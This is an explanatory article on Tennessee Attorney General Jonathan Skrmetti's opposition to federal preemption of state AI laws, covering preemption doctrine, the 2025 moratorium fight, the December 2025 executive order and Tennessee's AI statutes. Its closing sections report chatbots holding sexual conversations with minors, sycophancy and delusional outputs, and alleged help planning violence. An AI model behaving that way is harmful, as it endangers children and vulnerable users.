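# Jonathan Skrmetti's opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws

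## Skrmetti's office and what preemption would take from it

Jonathan Skrmetti, a Republican, has been Attorney General of Tennessee since 1 September 2022. He opposes federal measures that would stop states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence (AI) without putting federal rules in their place. He does not oppose federal AI rules as such, and has called one uniform set of rules the ideal. Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. What it would take from Skrmetti's office depends on what powers a Tennessee attorney general has and on which federal measure is at issue, since people in American politics use the word for several measures that work quite differently.

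### The man and the appointment

Before becoming attorney general, Skrmetti worked mostly as a government lawyer. *Tennessee Supreme Court Selects Jonathan Skrmetti As Attorney General*, the Tennessee court system's announcement of his appointment, lists five years as a trial attorney in the Civil Rights Division of the US Department of Justice, then three as a federal prosecutor in Memphis, from 2011 to 2014. He then became a partner at the law firm Butler Snow in Memphis. From 2018 to late 2021 he was Tennessee's chief deputy attorney general, managing about 160 attorneys and helping to negotiate a $26 billion multistate opioid settlement. After that, he served as chief counsel to Governor Bill Lee until his appointment.

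He also taught cyberlaw, the law of computers and the internet, as an adjunct professor at the University of Memphis. In an interview on *On the AGenda*, the law firm Steptoe's podcast about state attorneys general, he called this "probably the single most significant substantive piece of background" for the work his office now does. He told his students that law always lags technology, and that clumsy attempts to catch up, or to guess where a technology is going, produce bad law that inhibits innovation. Supporters of preemption make the same complaint about state AI laws, so he agrees with more of their argument than one might expect.

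The judges of the Tennessee Supreme Court appoint the state's attorney general for eight years. No other state does it this way, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's Office in *Jonathan Skrmetti Sworn in as Tennessee's 28th Attorney General* (2022). Skrmetti's term runs until 1 September 2030. He told Steptoe that the system makes the office "a little bit nerdier" and a little less partisan. He added that companies under investigation gain nothing by mentioning their friendship with the governor or their gifts to local charities, because he runs no campaign that such friends could help.

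When the court chose Skrmetti, WPLN's *Legal advisor to Gov. Bill Lee tapped as next Tennessee attorney general* reported that he would be the third attorney general in a row to have recently served as the sitting governor's legal adviser. Skrmetti himself says that a "very aggressive conservative legislature" has drawn the office into more political litigation than it used to handle. Still, he can probably disagree with a Republican White House at less risk to his job than a colleague who has to win a primary. That can't explain much of his position on AI, though, because dozens of attorneys general have taken the same side, and most of them are elected.

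### What the office can do

The attorney general is primarily the state's lawyer. Tennessee Courts' *Tennessee Attorney General and Reporter*, a summary prepared for applicants in 2022, lists duties that include directing civil cases in which the state or its agencies have an interest, advising the governor and legislators, writing formal legal opinions, and handling criminal appeals. Voters in each district elect their own attorney for the state, under a constitutional provision reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Tennessee Attorney General*, and these district attorneys bring most prosecutions. Skrmetti can start a criminal case only in narrow circumstances. If an AI product injures a child in Tennessee, he can sue, but he ordinarily cannot bring criminal charges.

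Skrmetti's authority to sue is widest in consumer protection and antitrust. He told Steptoe that his authority there is "plenary", or full, and that this is the one area where he sets policy himself, choosing the targets and judging the harms. In other areas he represents clients, who decide what they want. He has said that he would be very uneasy about putting consumers' interests below those of elected officials. Many of the laws he uses do not mention AI. Bans on deceptive business practices and on price fixing among competitors are generally applicable laws, meaning they treat AI like everything else. He has applied the price-fixing ban to property companies that pooled pricing data through an algorithm. In his view, a company may not use a "black box" to do what it may not do in person.

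Justia's *§ 8-6-109. Duties* (2021), the text of the governing statute, also requires the attorney general to defend the constitutionality of laws that the legislature passes for the whole state. He may decline if he thinks a law is unconstitutional, but he must then notify the speakers of both houses, who can hire other counsel. So if a company or the US Department of Justice sued to strike down a Tennessee AI law, Skrmetti's office would normally defend it. When he argues that states should keep such laws, he is speaking partly for the state as its lawyer. Almost any attorney general in his position would have some reason to argue the same, which makes it harder to judge how much of the position is personal conviction.

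### Four measures and one chatbot rule

Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" even when state law conflicts with it. Adkins and Pepper (2023) divide preemption into two kinds in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for Congress. It is express when the words of a federal statute or regulation displace state law, and implied when a court infers from the structure or purpose of a federal law that Congress meant to displace state law. According to an earlier edition, the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019), courts may draw that inference when federal rules are so pervasive that they leave no room for state ones, or when state and federal law conflict. The two conflict when nobody could obey both at once or when the state law gets in the way of what Congress was trying to do.

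In political debate, "preemption" goes beyond the legal doctrine to include measures that displace no law. Supporters of preemption often avoid the word. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI observes that they now call it a "federal framework" because the public likes the idea of a federal AI policy much more than the idea of stopping states from having one. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) calls the phrase a euphemism.

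To see how the measures differ, suppose Tennessee bans companies from offering chatbots that hold sexual conversations with children and lets the attorney general sue those that do. The example is invented, but the Associated Press report *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) lists chatbots' interactions with children among the things states are now scrutinising.

Congress could replace the Tennessee rule with a federal chatbot rule. Children in Tennessee would still have a law protecting them, though it could be better or worse than the old one. If Congress let only a federal agency enforce it, Skrmetti would lose both the state rule and any role in enforcing the new one. If Congress allowed concurrent enforcement, in which state attorneys general enforce a federal law alongside federal agencies, he would lose Tennessee's wording but keep the power to sue. He told Steptoe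 that states would probably still need that power even under a comprehensive set of federal rules with someone to enforce them, because resources are limited.

A replacement law might not affect the hypothetical chatbot rule. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* says the draft would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. A Washington Legal Foundation commentary from the same month (WLF, 2026) says the draft would leave in place generally applicable laws and state laws on how companies deploy, offer or use AI systems. The chatbot rule concerns what a company offers to children, so it would probably survive, and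 Skrmetti's office would lose fairly little even though the bill is preemption in the full legal sense.

The moratorium proposed in Congress in 2025, by contrast, provided that for ten years no state "may enforce any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" or AI systems. Tennessee's chatbot rule would have remained law, but Skrmetti could not have enforced it, and no federal rule would have taken its place. The moratorium exempted state laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI, but a limit on chatbots does not do that.

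Skrmetti says the moratorium "would've taken us completely off the table for 10 years", but its text does not clearly support a claim that strong. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, treated it as an open question whether the ban covered only laws aimed at AI or also general laws that happen to affect it. The paper suggested that courts might choose the narrower reading because they start from a presumption against preemption. On that reading, Skrmetti could still have sued a company that assured parents its chatbot was safe for children when it knew otherwise, because that is ordinary deception. He would have had a much harder time suing a company that had promised nothing. An AI-specific rule would help in that second case, but the moratorium would have suspended it.

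Whether Congress may impose a bare ban is disputed. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that kept states from authorising sports betting, holding that Congress cannot give orders to state legislatures. The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *Algorithmic Supremacy* reads the case as barring federal laws that prohibit state action, and sets the moratorium against that rule. Riggs disagrees in *Moratoria After Murphy*. The Court accepted in *Murphy* that valid preemption clauses often read like orders to the states, as the one protecting airlines from state regulation does. Its test is whether the federal law regulates private parties or gives them rights. Riggs argues that a moratorium gives people a right not to be subject to a certain kind of state law. The Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption clause on the ground that too little federal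 regulation came with it.

Riggs seems to have the stronger legal argument, though no court has ruled on an AI moratorium. He also thinks broad preemption with no federal standard would be a bad idea, which is close to Skrmetti's position. If Riggs is right about the law, opponents of such preemption will have to defeat it on policy grounds rather than constitutional ones.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) contrasts the House's direct ban with the Senate Commerce Committee's version, released on 5 June 2025, which would have denied federal broadband subsidies to states that chose to regulate AI. Under a measure like the Senate's, Skrmetti could go on enforcing the chatbot rule for as long as Tennessee kept it. The legislature and the governor would have to decide whether keeping the rule was worth losing the money.

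This pressure would vary by state. Bullock quotes the commentators Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who argued that small conservative states with large rural populations need the broadband funds, while California and New York can do without them and keep their tech laws. Tennessee is fairly rural and has a Republican government, so it looks more like the states that would accept the condition. Courts treat a funding condition as unconstitutional once a state has no real choice but to accept it, but nobody yet knows when a condition on broadband money would reach that point.

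An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The President can use one only to announce policy and direct federal officials. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, made this point before President Trump signed his order on state AI laws in December 2025. LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* quotes him as saying that Congress could in theory preempt the states, but an executive order could not. Skrmetti could still have enforced the chatbot rule after the signing.

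Such an order can still cause trouble for a state, because federal lawyers may sue and agencies may look for grants to withhold. The rule could be a target even though it concerns children. The order exempts child-safety laws, but Bullock points out that the exemption covers only the legislative proposal the White House was to draft, and does not bind the officials who bring lawsuits or review grants. Litigation can also stop a law quickly. In April 2026, as WLF recounts, the Justice Department joined a suit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's AI law, and the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. The court blocked the law three days later. Much therefore depends on whether a state's attorney general is willing to defend its law, and in Tennessee Skrmetti would make that decision.

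### How to read a multistate letter

Much of the public evidence about Skrmetti's views comes from multistate letters, which are public letters that many attorneys general sign together, often through the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), a nonpartisan body. These letters have no legal force. Some ask the federal government to act. The Tennessee Attorney General's Office's *Newsroom* reports that in September 2026 Skrmetti and 48 colleagues pressed the Federal Communications Commission for stricter rules against robocalls. Other letters warn companies. Skrmetti calls this "planting a marker", so that a company that ignores the warning cannot later claim that a lawsuit surprised it.

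Some states that sign a letter are more involved than others. Skrmetti advises companies that receive one to find out which states are leading. He told Steptoe that the leaders sign first and everyone else follows in alphabetical order. In joint investigations and lawsuits, he said, some states care a great deal and pour in resources, "and the rest of us are along for the ride." Although he wasn't talking about letters, the remark must apply to them at least as much, since signing one takes an office far less work than years of litigation.

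An attorney general's signature on a joint letter is fairly weak evidence of what he thinks. It shows that he could accept a text that dozens of Republican and Democratic offices also accepted, but not which arguments moved him or what he would have cut. In a speech or an interview he chooses the points himself and may say things a coalition has no need to say, as Skrmetti did when he remarked that the ideal would be a single set of rules for the whole country. Interviews can be biased too. The hosts of the Steptoe podcast defend companies against attorneys general, and a guest might well want to sound reasonable to their clients. The May 2025 letter against the moratorium, which *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort* (Gorecki, Chun and Singer, 2025) reported at the time, falls between an ordinary signature and an interview as evidence of Skrmetti's views, because the wording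 had to suit 40 attorneys general but he was one of those who led it.

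## The letters against federal preemption in 2025, and what followed

The May 2025 letter responded to a few paragraphs of provisions that the House Energy and Commerce Committee had approved days earlier as part of a budget bill. They were in a section that otherwise gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems, partly with commercial AI. In the text sent to the full House (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), the ten-year ban on enforcement applied to states and local governments, and covered laws on AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems".

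The term "automated decision system" covered more than most people would call AI. It included any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, warned in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the same term in the Senate's version could block state oversight of insurance algorithms and utility rates.

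### What the ban spared

The bill exempted state laws that mainly remove legal obstacles to AI or streamline procedures such as licensing and zoning. It also exempted requirements under generally applicable laws that treated AI the same way as other systems that do a comparable job. This second exemption mattered most to Skrmetti because so many of his office's cases rest on general laws.

The bill's exception was poorly drafted. It joined its descriptions of exempt laws with "and", so a court could read them as conditions that a law had to meet all at once. On this strict reading, the exception would not cover Tennessee's ban on deceptive business practices, which treats AI like everything else but is not mainly meant to speed up its adoption. The text that the U.S. House of Representatives passed on 22 May kept this "and", but put an "or" before a new exception for criminal penalties. That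 makes the strict reading a little more plausible, since the drafters evidently wrote "or" when they wanted alternatives.

Tennessee would have had good answers to the strict reading, which gives the words about generally applicable laws almost no effect. Courts dislike reading a statute that way. The state could also have argued that a ban on deception does not regulate AI and so needs no exception. Gorecki and colleagues thought the provision did not appear intended to affect neutral laws of this kind. They are probably right about the intention, but a company facing a Tennessee lawsuit could still have opened with a respectable argument for preemption.

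The changes made before the 215–214 House vote included a new exception for criminal penalties, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The exception did little for Skrmetti because it protected the work of Tennessee's district attorneys but not his civil suits.

### The letter of 16 May 2025

Skrmetti led the letter with the attorneys general of Colorado, New Hampshire and Vermont, and 36 others joined them, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (2025). The usual count of 40 includes American Samoa, the US Virgin Islands and the District of Columbia, which probably explains why the Elizabethton Star's July 2025 op-ed *On AI, Congress just provided a huge win for children* put the number of state attorneys general at 37.

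The letter opens by calling the moratorium "sweeping and wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts" to prevent known harms, and says that hundreds of existing and pending state laws are at stake. It lists laws against AI-generated explicit material and against deepfakes that mislead voters or consumers, protections for renters whose landlords set rents by algorithm, limits on spam calls and texts, requirements to tell people when they are dealing with certain kinds of AI, and protection of people's identities in endorsements and other AI-generated content. It also includes parts of broader privacy laws, such as a consumer's right to opt out of some automated decisions.

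The letter cites two Tennessee laws, the state's privacy law and a 2024 law on AI-generated child abuse material. Its footnote on identity protection omits the ELVIS Act, Tennessee's law protecting a person's voice and likeness. The omission is odd because Tennessee co-led the letter and the state's politicians cited the ELVIS Act more than any other law in the months that followed. Six days after the letter, the House exempted criminal penalties from the moratorium. This eased at least one concern raised in the letter, because the moratorium would no longer have blocked prosecutions over abuse material.

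The letter mainly objects that the bill would remove these laws and put nothing in their place. It calls a broad ban "irresponsible" while Congress fails to act. The bill's text supports this objection, since the money in the same section was for the government's own computers and the section contained no new rules to protect the public. But Skrmetti's press release overstated the effect when it said the ban would leave AI "entirely unregulated at any level". Federal laws against fraud, price fixing and deceptive business practices would still have applied to companies that use AI.

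The attorneys general concede that AI raises national security questions that belong to the federal government, and that America must lead in AI. They offer to work with Congress on a federal regime and repeat a request from 2023, when Skrmetti and three colleagues led a joint comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. According to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Urges Federal Agency to Prioritize Transparent, Risk-Based Approach*, the comment proposed closer oversight for AI that makes decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on people. It also asked that state attorneys general have concurrent authority to enforce any federal AI law or standards, according to the Illinois Attorney General, who lists 23 states and territories as supporting the comment.

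In the 2023 comment, Skrmetti asked for federal AI rules, and for a share in enforcing them, two years before anyone in the House proposed the moratorium. That makes it more useful evidence of his views than a similar statement made after the proposal, when opponents of a ban had an obvious reason to say they would welcome some other federal law, especially one that Congress was unlikely to pass.

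### Broadband money and the 99–1 vote

The House bill was a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority, but the Senate's Byrd rule lets senators object to provisions in such bills that have little to do with the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore needed a version of the moratorium that involved money. His later draft added $500 million to the federal broadband programme, known as BEAD, for states that agreed not to enforce their AI laws. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, allowed the provision.

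Cruz maintained that the condition applied only to the new $500 million. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, found a wider risk in a clause that let the Commerce Department take back grants. A state that accepted any of the new money and later broke the condition, even by accident, could have lost its share of the $42.45 billion already awarded. Cantwell argued that every state would have to certify compliance, even those that wanted none of the new money, and gave the example of Utah and its $317 million. Bullock and Arnold's reading seems safer. They saw a danger to states that refused the new money only if the department first withdrew their grants for another reason, such as poor performance, and then offered those funds again on the new terms.

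They also thought that companies could probably sue to enforce the ban, because the draft flatly barred participating states from enforcing their AI laws. If Tennessee had accepted the money, a chatbot company might have sued Skrmetti without waiting for the Commerce Department to act.

On 18 June 2025, Cantwell and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, held an online press conference with Skrmetti and Nick Brown, Washington's Democratic attorney general. In the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript, *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium* (2025), Skrmetti cited two cases, Agri Stats and RealPage, in which he said AI helped meat producers and landlords collude on prices. He granted that traditional laws clearly cover some of this behaviour and that the states "would have an argument under the exception". But he feared that AI products would outgrow existing laws,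 and that technology companies would claim the moratorium blocked any consumer protection case with an AI component. This claim is more careful than his remark that the moratorium would have taken the states "completely off the table", and the moratorium's muddled exceptions support it.

The others were less careful. Blackburn said that the moratorium would stop Tennessee from implementing the ELVIS Act, but Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* lists the Act only among laws that "could be preempted". Brown said that Washington's law against sharing fabricated sexual images would become invalid, but according to Cantwell's summary, criminal penalties for such images would survive, and victims might keep their right to sue under Washington's law.

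Skrmetti also planned to lobby senators in private. The Washington Stand's *A 10-Year AI Moratorium Will Leave Americans ‘Manipulated’* (2025), an article based on a radio interview he gave the day before the press conference, says that he planned to brief members of both parties that week. The article records only the plan, so it doesn't show whom he met or whether he changed a vote.

Blackburn reached a deal with Cruz that would have cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted certain state laws, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. She then dropped the deal. In a statement that MeriTalk published, she said the wording was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", and that Congress should not block the states until it had passed preemptive laws of its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment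 by Blackburn and Cantwell to strike the moratorium.

The opposition was less solid than the 99–1 margin suggests. Cruz could not gather enough support and voted against his own provision, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium*. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. A few days earlier, the Senate had been close to a five-year ban, and Blackburn had agreed to one. Many of the 99 probably voted against the provision because it was already going to fail, so the vote is weak evidence of how many senators object to preemption itself.

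The attorneys general probably deserve some credit for the moratorium's defeat, but many others opposed it too. They acted before the House voted, their list of threatened laws gave senators specific laws to defend, and both parties could quote them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from the Democratic side, also names 17 Republican governors, along with organisations from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) describes a letter from 520 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties. Axios (2025) reported that Republican opponents in the Senate were worried about the broadband grants as well as their states' AI laws. Cruz's draft made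 the grants an issue, and would have done so without any letter.

Skrmetti's own influence is even harder to measure. He stood beside Senator Marsha Blackburn at a press conference two weeks before her decision ended the compromise, and her office's announcement of the result, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), includes a statement in which he thanks her. They were plainly allies, but she opposed the moratorium at that press conference and still went on to negotiate with Cruz, so their alliance does not explain why she walked away from the deal.

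### The defence bill and a second letter

Supporters of the moratorium tried again in the autumn through the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) reported that President Trump backed the effort this time. On 25 November NAAG sent congressional leaders another letter. JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) quotes its request that they "not inject an AI moratorium" into the defence bill.

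The second letter cites much the same kinds of state law as the first but emphasizes injuries to people more. It warns of scams, "delusional" AI outputs that endanger mental health, and AI tools that engage children in highly inappropriate ways. Reuters' *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block AI* (2025) reports that states were by then worried about injuries and deaths that people attributed to chatbots. The attorneys general again invited Congress to develop federal rules with them.

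Tennessee signed the November letter but was not one of its lead states, which were New Hampshire, New York, North Carolina and Utah (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). Skrmetti's signature is therefore weaker evidence of his views than his leadership in May.

The press release from the National Association of Attorneys General lists 36 signatories: 32 states, three territories and the District of Columbia. Reuters counted 35 states because it included the territories. Six states that signed in May are missing: Arkansas, Colorado, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Virginia. Idaho and the Northern Mariana Islands are new. (NAAG's separate page for the letter has "NE", the abbreviation for Nebraska, where the release has Nevada. Nevada signed in May, so this is probably a slip.)

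Colorado's Democratic attorney general, Phil Weiser, who had led the May letter with Skrmetti, is missing from the shorter list because he sent his own letter. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, he joined his colleagues in urging Congress to reject a broad moratorium. The absence of the other five does not by itself mean that they had changed their minds, even though the President had taken a side and most of the missing states have Republican attorneys general.

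Weiser's letter also goes further towards preemption than either joint letter. He says that in most areas the best arrangement would be a uniform federal standard that overrides state law and that state attorneys general can enforce. He warns of a "patchwork quilt" of state rules and admits that Colorado's own AI discrimination law has "much room for improvement". Two of the four leaders of the May letter, a Democrat and a Republican, were thus happy in principle with one set of national rules.

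### The executive order and the position in December 2026

Congress left the moratorium out of the defence bill, so Trump signed an executive order instead on 11 December 2025. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue over state AI laws and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered too burdensome. He again used broadband money as leverage. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal AI disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state ones. For the longer term, he called for legislation that would "forbid state laws that conflict" with the order's policy (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026), while protecting children, copyright and communities and preventing censorship.

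No public statement by Skrmetti on the order has turned up. It is also unclear whether Tennessee signed a letter about preemption that a group of attorneys general sent to the Federal Communications Commission later that month. His opposition to the moratorium in Congress is therefore much better documented than his view of the President's attempt to get a similar result without Congress.

Blackburn, who had led the fight against the moratorium, worked on the federal replacement. The Washington Times reports that she had discussed a national framework with Trump, who suggested that she work with David Sacks, his AI adviser. Her bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would among other things collect data on AI incidents and make the federal centre for AI standards permanent, according to a supporter quoted in her office's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*. In The Daily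 Signal's *Why America Needs One Rulebook for AI*, she argues for national rules in place of a blanket moratorium and still boasts of the 99–1 vote. She had already said in July 2025 that the states should keep their powers until Congress passed preemptive laws, though some will see a reversal here.

Congress had still not passed a general law preempting state AI laws by early December 2026. Federal pressure on the states has come partly through the courts, most visibly in xAI's suit against Colorado, in which Weiser's office agreed to pause enforcement. Weiser had promised in his November letter to defend Colorado in court if the administration withheld the state's funds, but he had also asked the legislature to revise the law. The case is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if the Justice Department challenged a law that Skrmetti wanted to keep.

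The proposals now in Congress differ considerably in how far they would preempt state law. Unlike June's draft Great American AI Act, which would suspend some state laws, three later proposals for regulating the most advanced AI would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). One comes from Representative Lori Trahan, who also co-released the June draft. Another, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model. The third, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Under any of the three, Tennessee could keep a stricter law and Skrmetti could continue to enforce it.

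## The AI harms and state laws he wants to keep within reach

How much any of these proposals would restrict Skrmetti depends on which laws he uses against which harms. Tennessee has a few statutes written with AI in mind, but others do most of the enforcement. Against the AI harms he talks about most, he has relied on public warnings and on consumer protection and antitrust laws that long predate chatbots.

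### Laws written for AI

Tennessee's governor and legislature, not Skrmetti, enacted the ELVIS Act. Governor Lee supported the bill when it was introduced in January 2024, and both houses passed it unanimously (Rothman, 2024, *Tennessee Legislature Sends Right of Publicity Bill to Governor’s Desk*). Lee signed it that March to protect the state's music industry, which supports more than 61,000 jobs, according to the Tennessee Governor's Office (*PHOTOS*, 2024).

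A 1984 Tennessee law already let people sue anyone who knowingly used their name, photograph or likeness to advertise or sell something without their consent. The law did not cover voices, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) points out, so it was of little use to a singer whose voice somebody had cloned. The new Act, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 588* (2024), adds voices and defines a voice as a sound that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it is the real voice or a simulation.

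The legislature also created two new grounds for a lawsuit. A person is now liable for making someone's voice or likeness available to the public knowing that that person had not authorised it. A person is also liable for distributing software or another tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable individual's photograph, voice or likeness, knowing that the individual had not agreed.

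People can sue over the use of their voices or likenesses, and their heirs can sue for at least ten years after their death. A record company with an exclusive contract can sue on an artist's behalf. The Act exempts several uses to the extent that the First Amendment protects them: news and sports coverage, criticism, satire and parody, fleeting uses, and film portrayals of real people that are not presented as authentic recordings.

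Lawyers at Phelps Dunbar have criticised both of the new grounds. Neither explicitly requires a commercial use, which creates tension with the First Amendment when somebody imitates a voice for artistic or political reasons. They also find it unclear whether a general-purpose AI system that can clone voices would count as a forbidden tool. The words "primary purpose or function" seem to favour the companies that make such systems, since cloning one particular person's voice is rarely the main thing the systems do.

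The Act never mentions artificial intelligence, and its rules on voices cover imitations by human impersonators as well as by computer programs. Tennessee could therefore have argued that those rules fell under the moratorium's exemption for generally applicable laws. That argument would have been harder to make for the rule on tools, because it is aimed at technology.

The ELVIS Act gives Skrmetti's office no role in bringing civil cases. The Right of Publicity Roadmap (2024), which prints the whole law with the changes marked, shows that before the Act unauthorised use was already a misdemeanour and the state could seize the goods involved. District attorneys would bring those prosecutions, leaving Skrmetti's office to handle appeals and defend the Act in court. If Congress blocked the Act, singers and record companies would lose far more than he would.

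His office has a similarly small part in Tennessee's law on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 911* (2024) changed a definition in the state's criminal law on the sexual exploitation of children to cover any computer-generated image, "including an image created, adapted, or modified by artificial intelligence". A second law, which Lee signed in 2025, covers software designed to produce such material. Possessing the software is a Class E felony and distributing it is a Class C felony, according to NewsTalk 98.7's *Legislation Cracking Down on AI-Generated Child Porn Signed into TN Law*.

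Laws against abuse material are among the most popular state AI laws, but they are weak examples of what Skrmetti would have lost under the moratorium that the House passed. It exempted criminal penalties, and district attorneys also prosecute these crimes.

### Requests to Congress

Attorneys general also focused on abuse material when they first asked Congress, almost unanimously, to act on AI. On 5 September 2023, the attorneys general of all 50 states, including Tennessee, the District of Columbia and three territories sent a joint letter to congressional leaders. Mississippi, North Carolina, Oregon and South Carolina led it, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (2023).

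They asked Congress first to set up an expert commission to study how people can use AI to exploit children, and then to legislate, for example by making existing federal restrictions on abuse material explicitly cover AI-generated images. The National Association of Attorneys General quotes their warning that "the proverbial walls of the city have already been breached". Ellen Rosenblum of Oregon, one of the letter's leaders, said in the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rosenblum to Congress* (2023) that "Congress needs to take the lead".

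Tennessee's legislature didn't wait for Congress and passed the change to the state's own definition seven months later, in April 2024. That June, Skrmetti and 43 other attorneys general endorsed a House bill by Representative Nick Langworthy, a New York Republican, to create the commission. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, its members would have recommended ways for law enforcement agencies to prevent, detect and prosecute child exploitation crimes committed with AI. In Legal Newsline's *Attorneys general endorse act addressing child exploitation through AI* (2025), Skrmetti says that AI could "promote prosperity and stretch the limits of our creativity" but that such powerful tools risk serious abuse.

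The officials who opposed the moratorium in 2025 had asked for federal action on AI during the previous two years. These positions are consistent, because Congress can widen a federal crime or appoint a commission without stopping Tennessee from prosecuting people under its own statute. But the two letters are weak evidence about Skrmetti in particular, since nearly everyone signed the first and other states led both.

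### Warnings to companies

Skrmetti has been much more prominent on chatbots that talk to children. On 28 May 2025, twelve days after the letter against the moratorium, he announced that he had joined a letter to Meta from 28 attorneys general, with Alan Wilson of South Carolina named first. Journalists had found that some of Meta's AI personas held graphic sexual conversations with users who said they were minors. One persona, with the voice of the wrestler and actor John Cena, described a sexual encounter to a user posing as a 14-year-old girl.

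The attorneys general asked Meta to say by 10 June whether it had deliberately removed safeguards, whether the personas could still do this, and whether it planned to stop them. Skrmetti also attacked the moratorium. He says in the Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Skrmetti Joins Coalition Urging Meta to Protect Kids* (2025) that if Congress suspended state enforcement for ten years, the Meta case would be "just the first of many AI-based horrors".

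Under the moratorium, anyone could still have written to Meta, because a letter does not enforce a law. But a company has less reason to answer an attorney general who cannot sue it, which is probably most of what Skrmetti feared.

He led the next letter himself, on 25 August 2025, with the attorneys general of Illinois, North Carolina and South Carolina. In it, 44 attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies and chatbot makers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Character Technologies, maker of the companion chatbot service Character.AI. A Reuters report on Meta's internal chatbot guidelines, summarised in Engadget's *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'*, prompted the letter. The guidelines allowed the chatbots to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children", some of them as young as eight according to the attorneys general.

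Skrmetti seems to have been angriest that people at Meta had approved this in writing. He says in the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025) that an algorithm that goes wrong can be fixed, but that it is different when the people running a company "adopt guidelines that affirmatively authorize grooming". The distinction also matters legally, because a written policy makes it much harder for a company to say that it did not know what its product might do.

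The letter, published by the National Association of Attorneys General (2025), contains few concrete demands, no questions and no deadline. The attorneys general tell the companies to see children "through the eyes of a parent, not the eyes of a predator", to err on the side of child safety, and not to hurt kids. They cite no AI statute. They say that Meta's conduct appears to break their criminal laws, that companies owe legal duties to children as consumers, and that conduct unlawful for a human is not excusable just because a machine does it. They also say they need the companies to succeed.

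Skrmetti later told Steptoe that he chose such a general warning because state enforcement tools are heavy-handed, so it is usually fairer to start with a lighter touch and let companies decide how to respond. Companies that ignore the letter cannot say later that they were "blindsided", he argued. He expected "emphatic follow-up at some point" if the largest AI companies kept misbehaving.

Much of the letter also sounds like him. In that interview, his first advice to technology companies was to "act like a parent", and he talked about bright lines and effects lasting for centuries, all of which are in the letter. He may have been repeating a text he had signed months before, but this letter is still better evidence of his own views than most multistate letters.

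Other states have done most of the follow-up so far. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen technology companies about chatbots' delusional outputs and sycophancy, their tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It is unclear whether Tennessee signed. A month later Kentucky sued Character.AI, the first state to bring a case over harm by a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026.

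On 14 October 2026 eight more states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps users plan violence. Tennessee was not among them, though seven of the eight have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry. Skrmetti does not appear to have sued a chatbot company.

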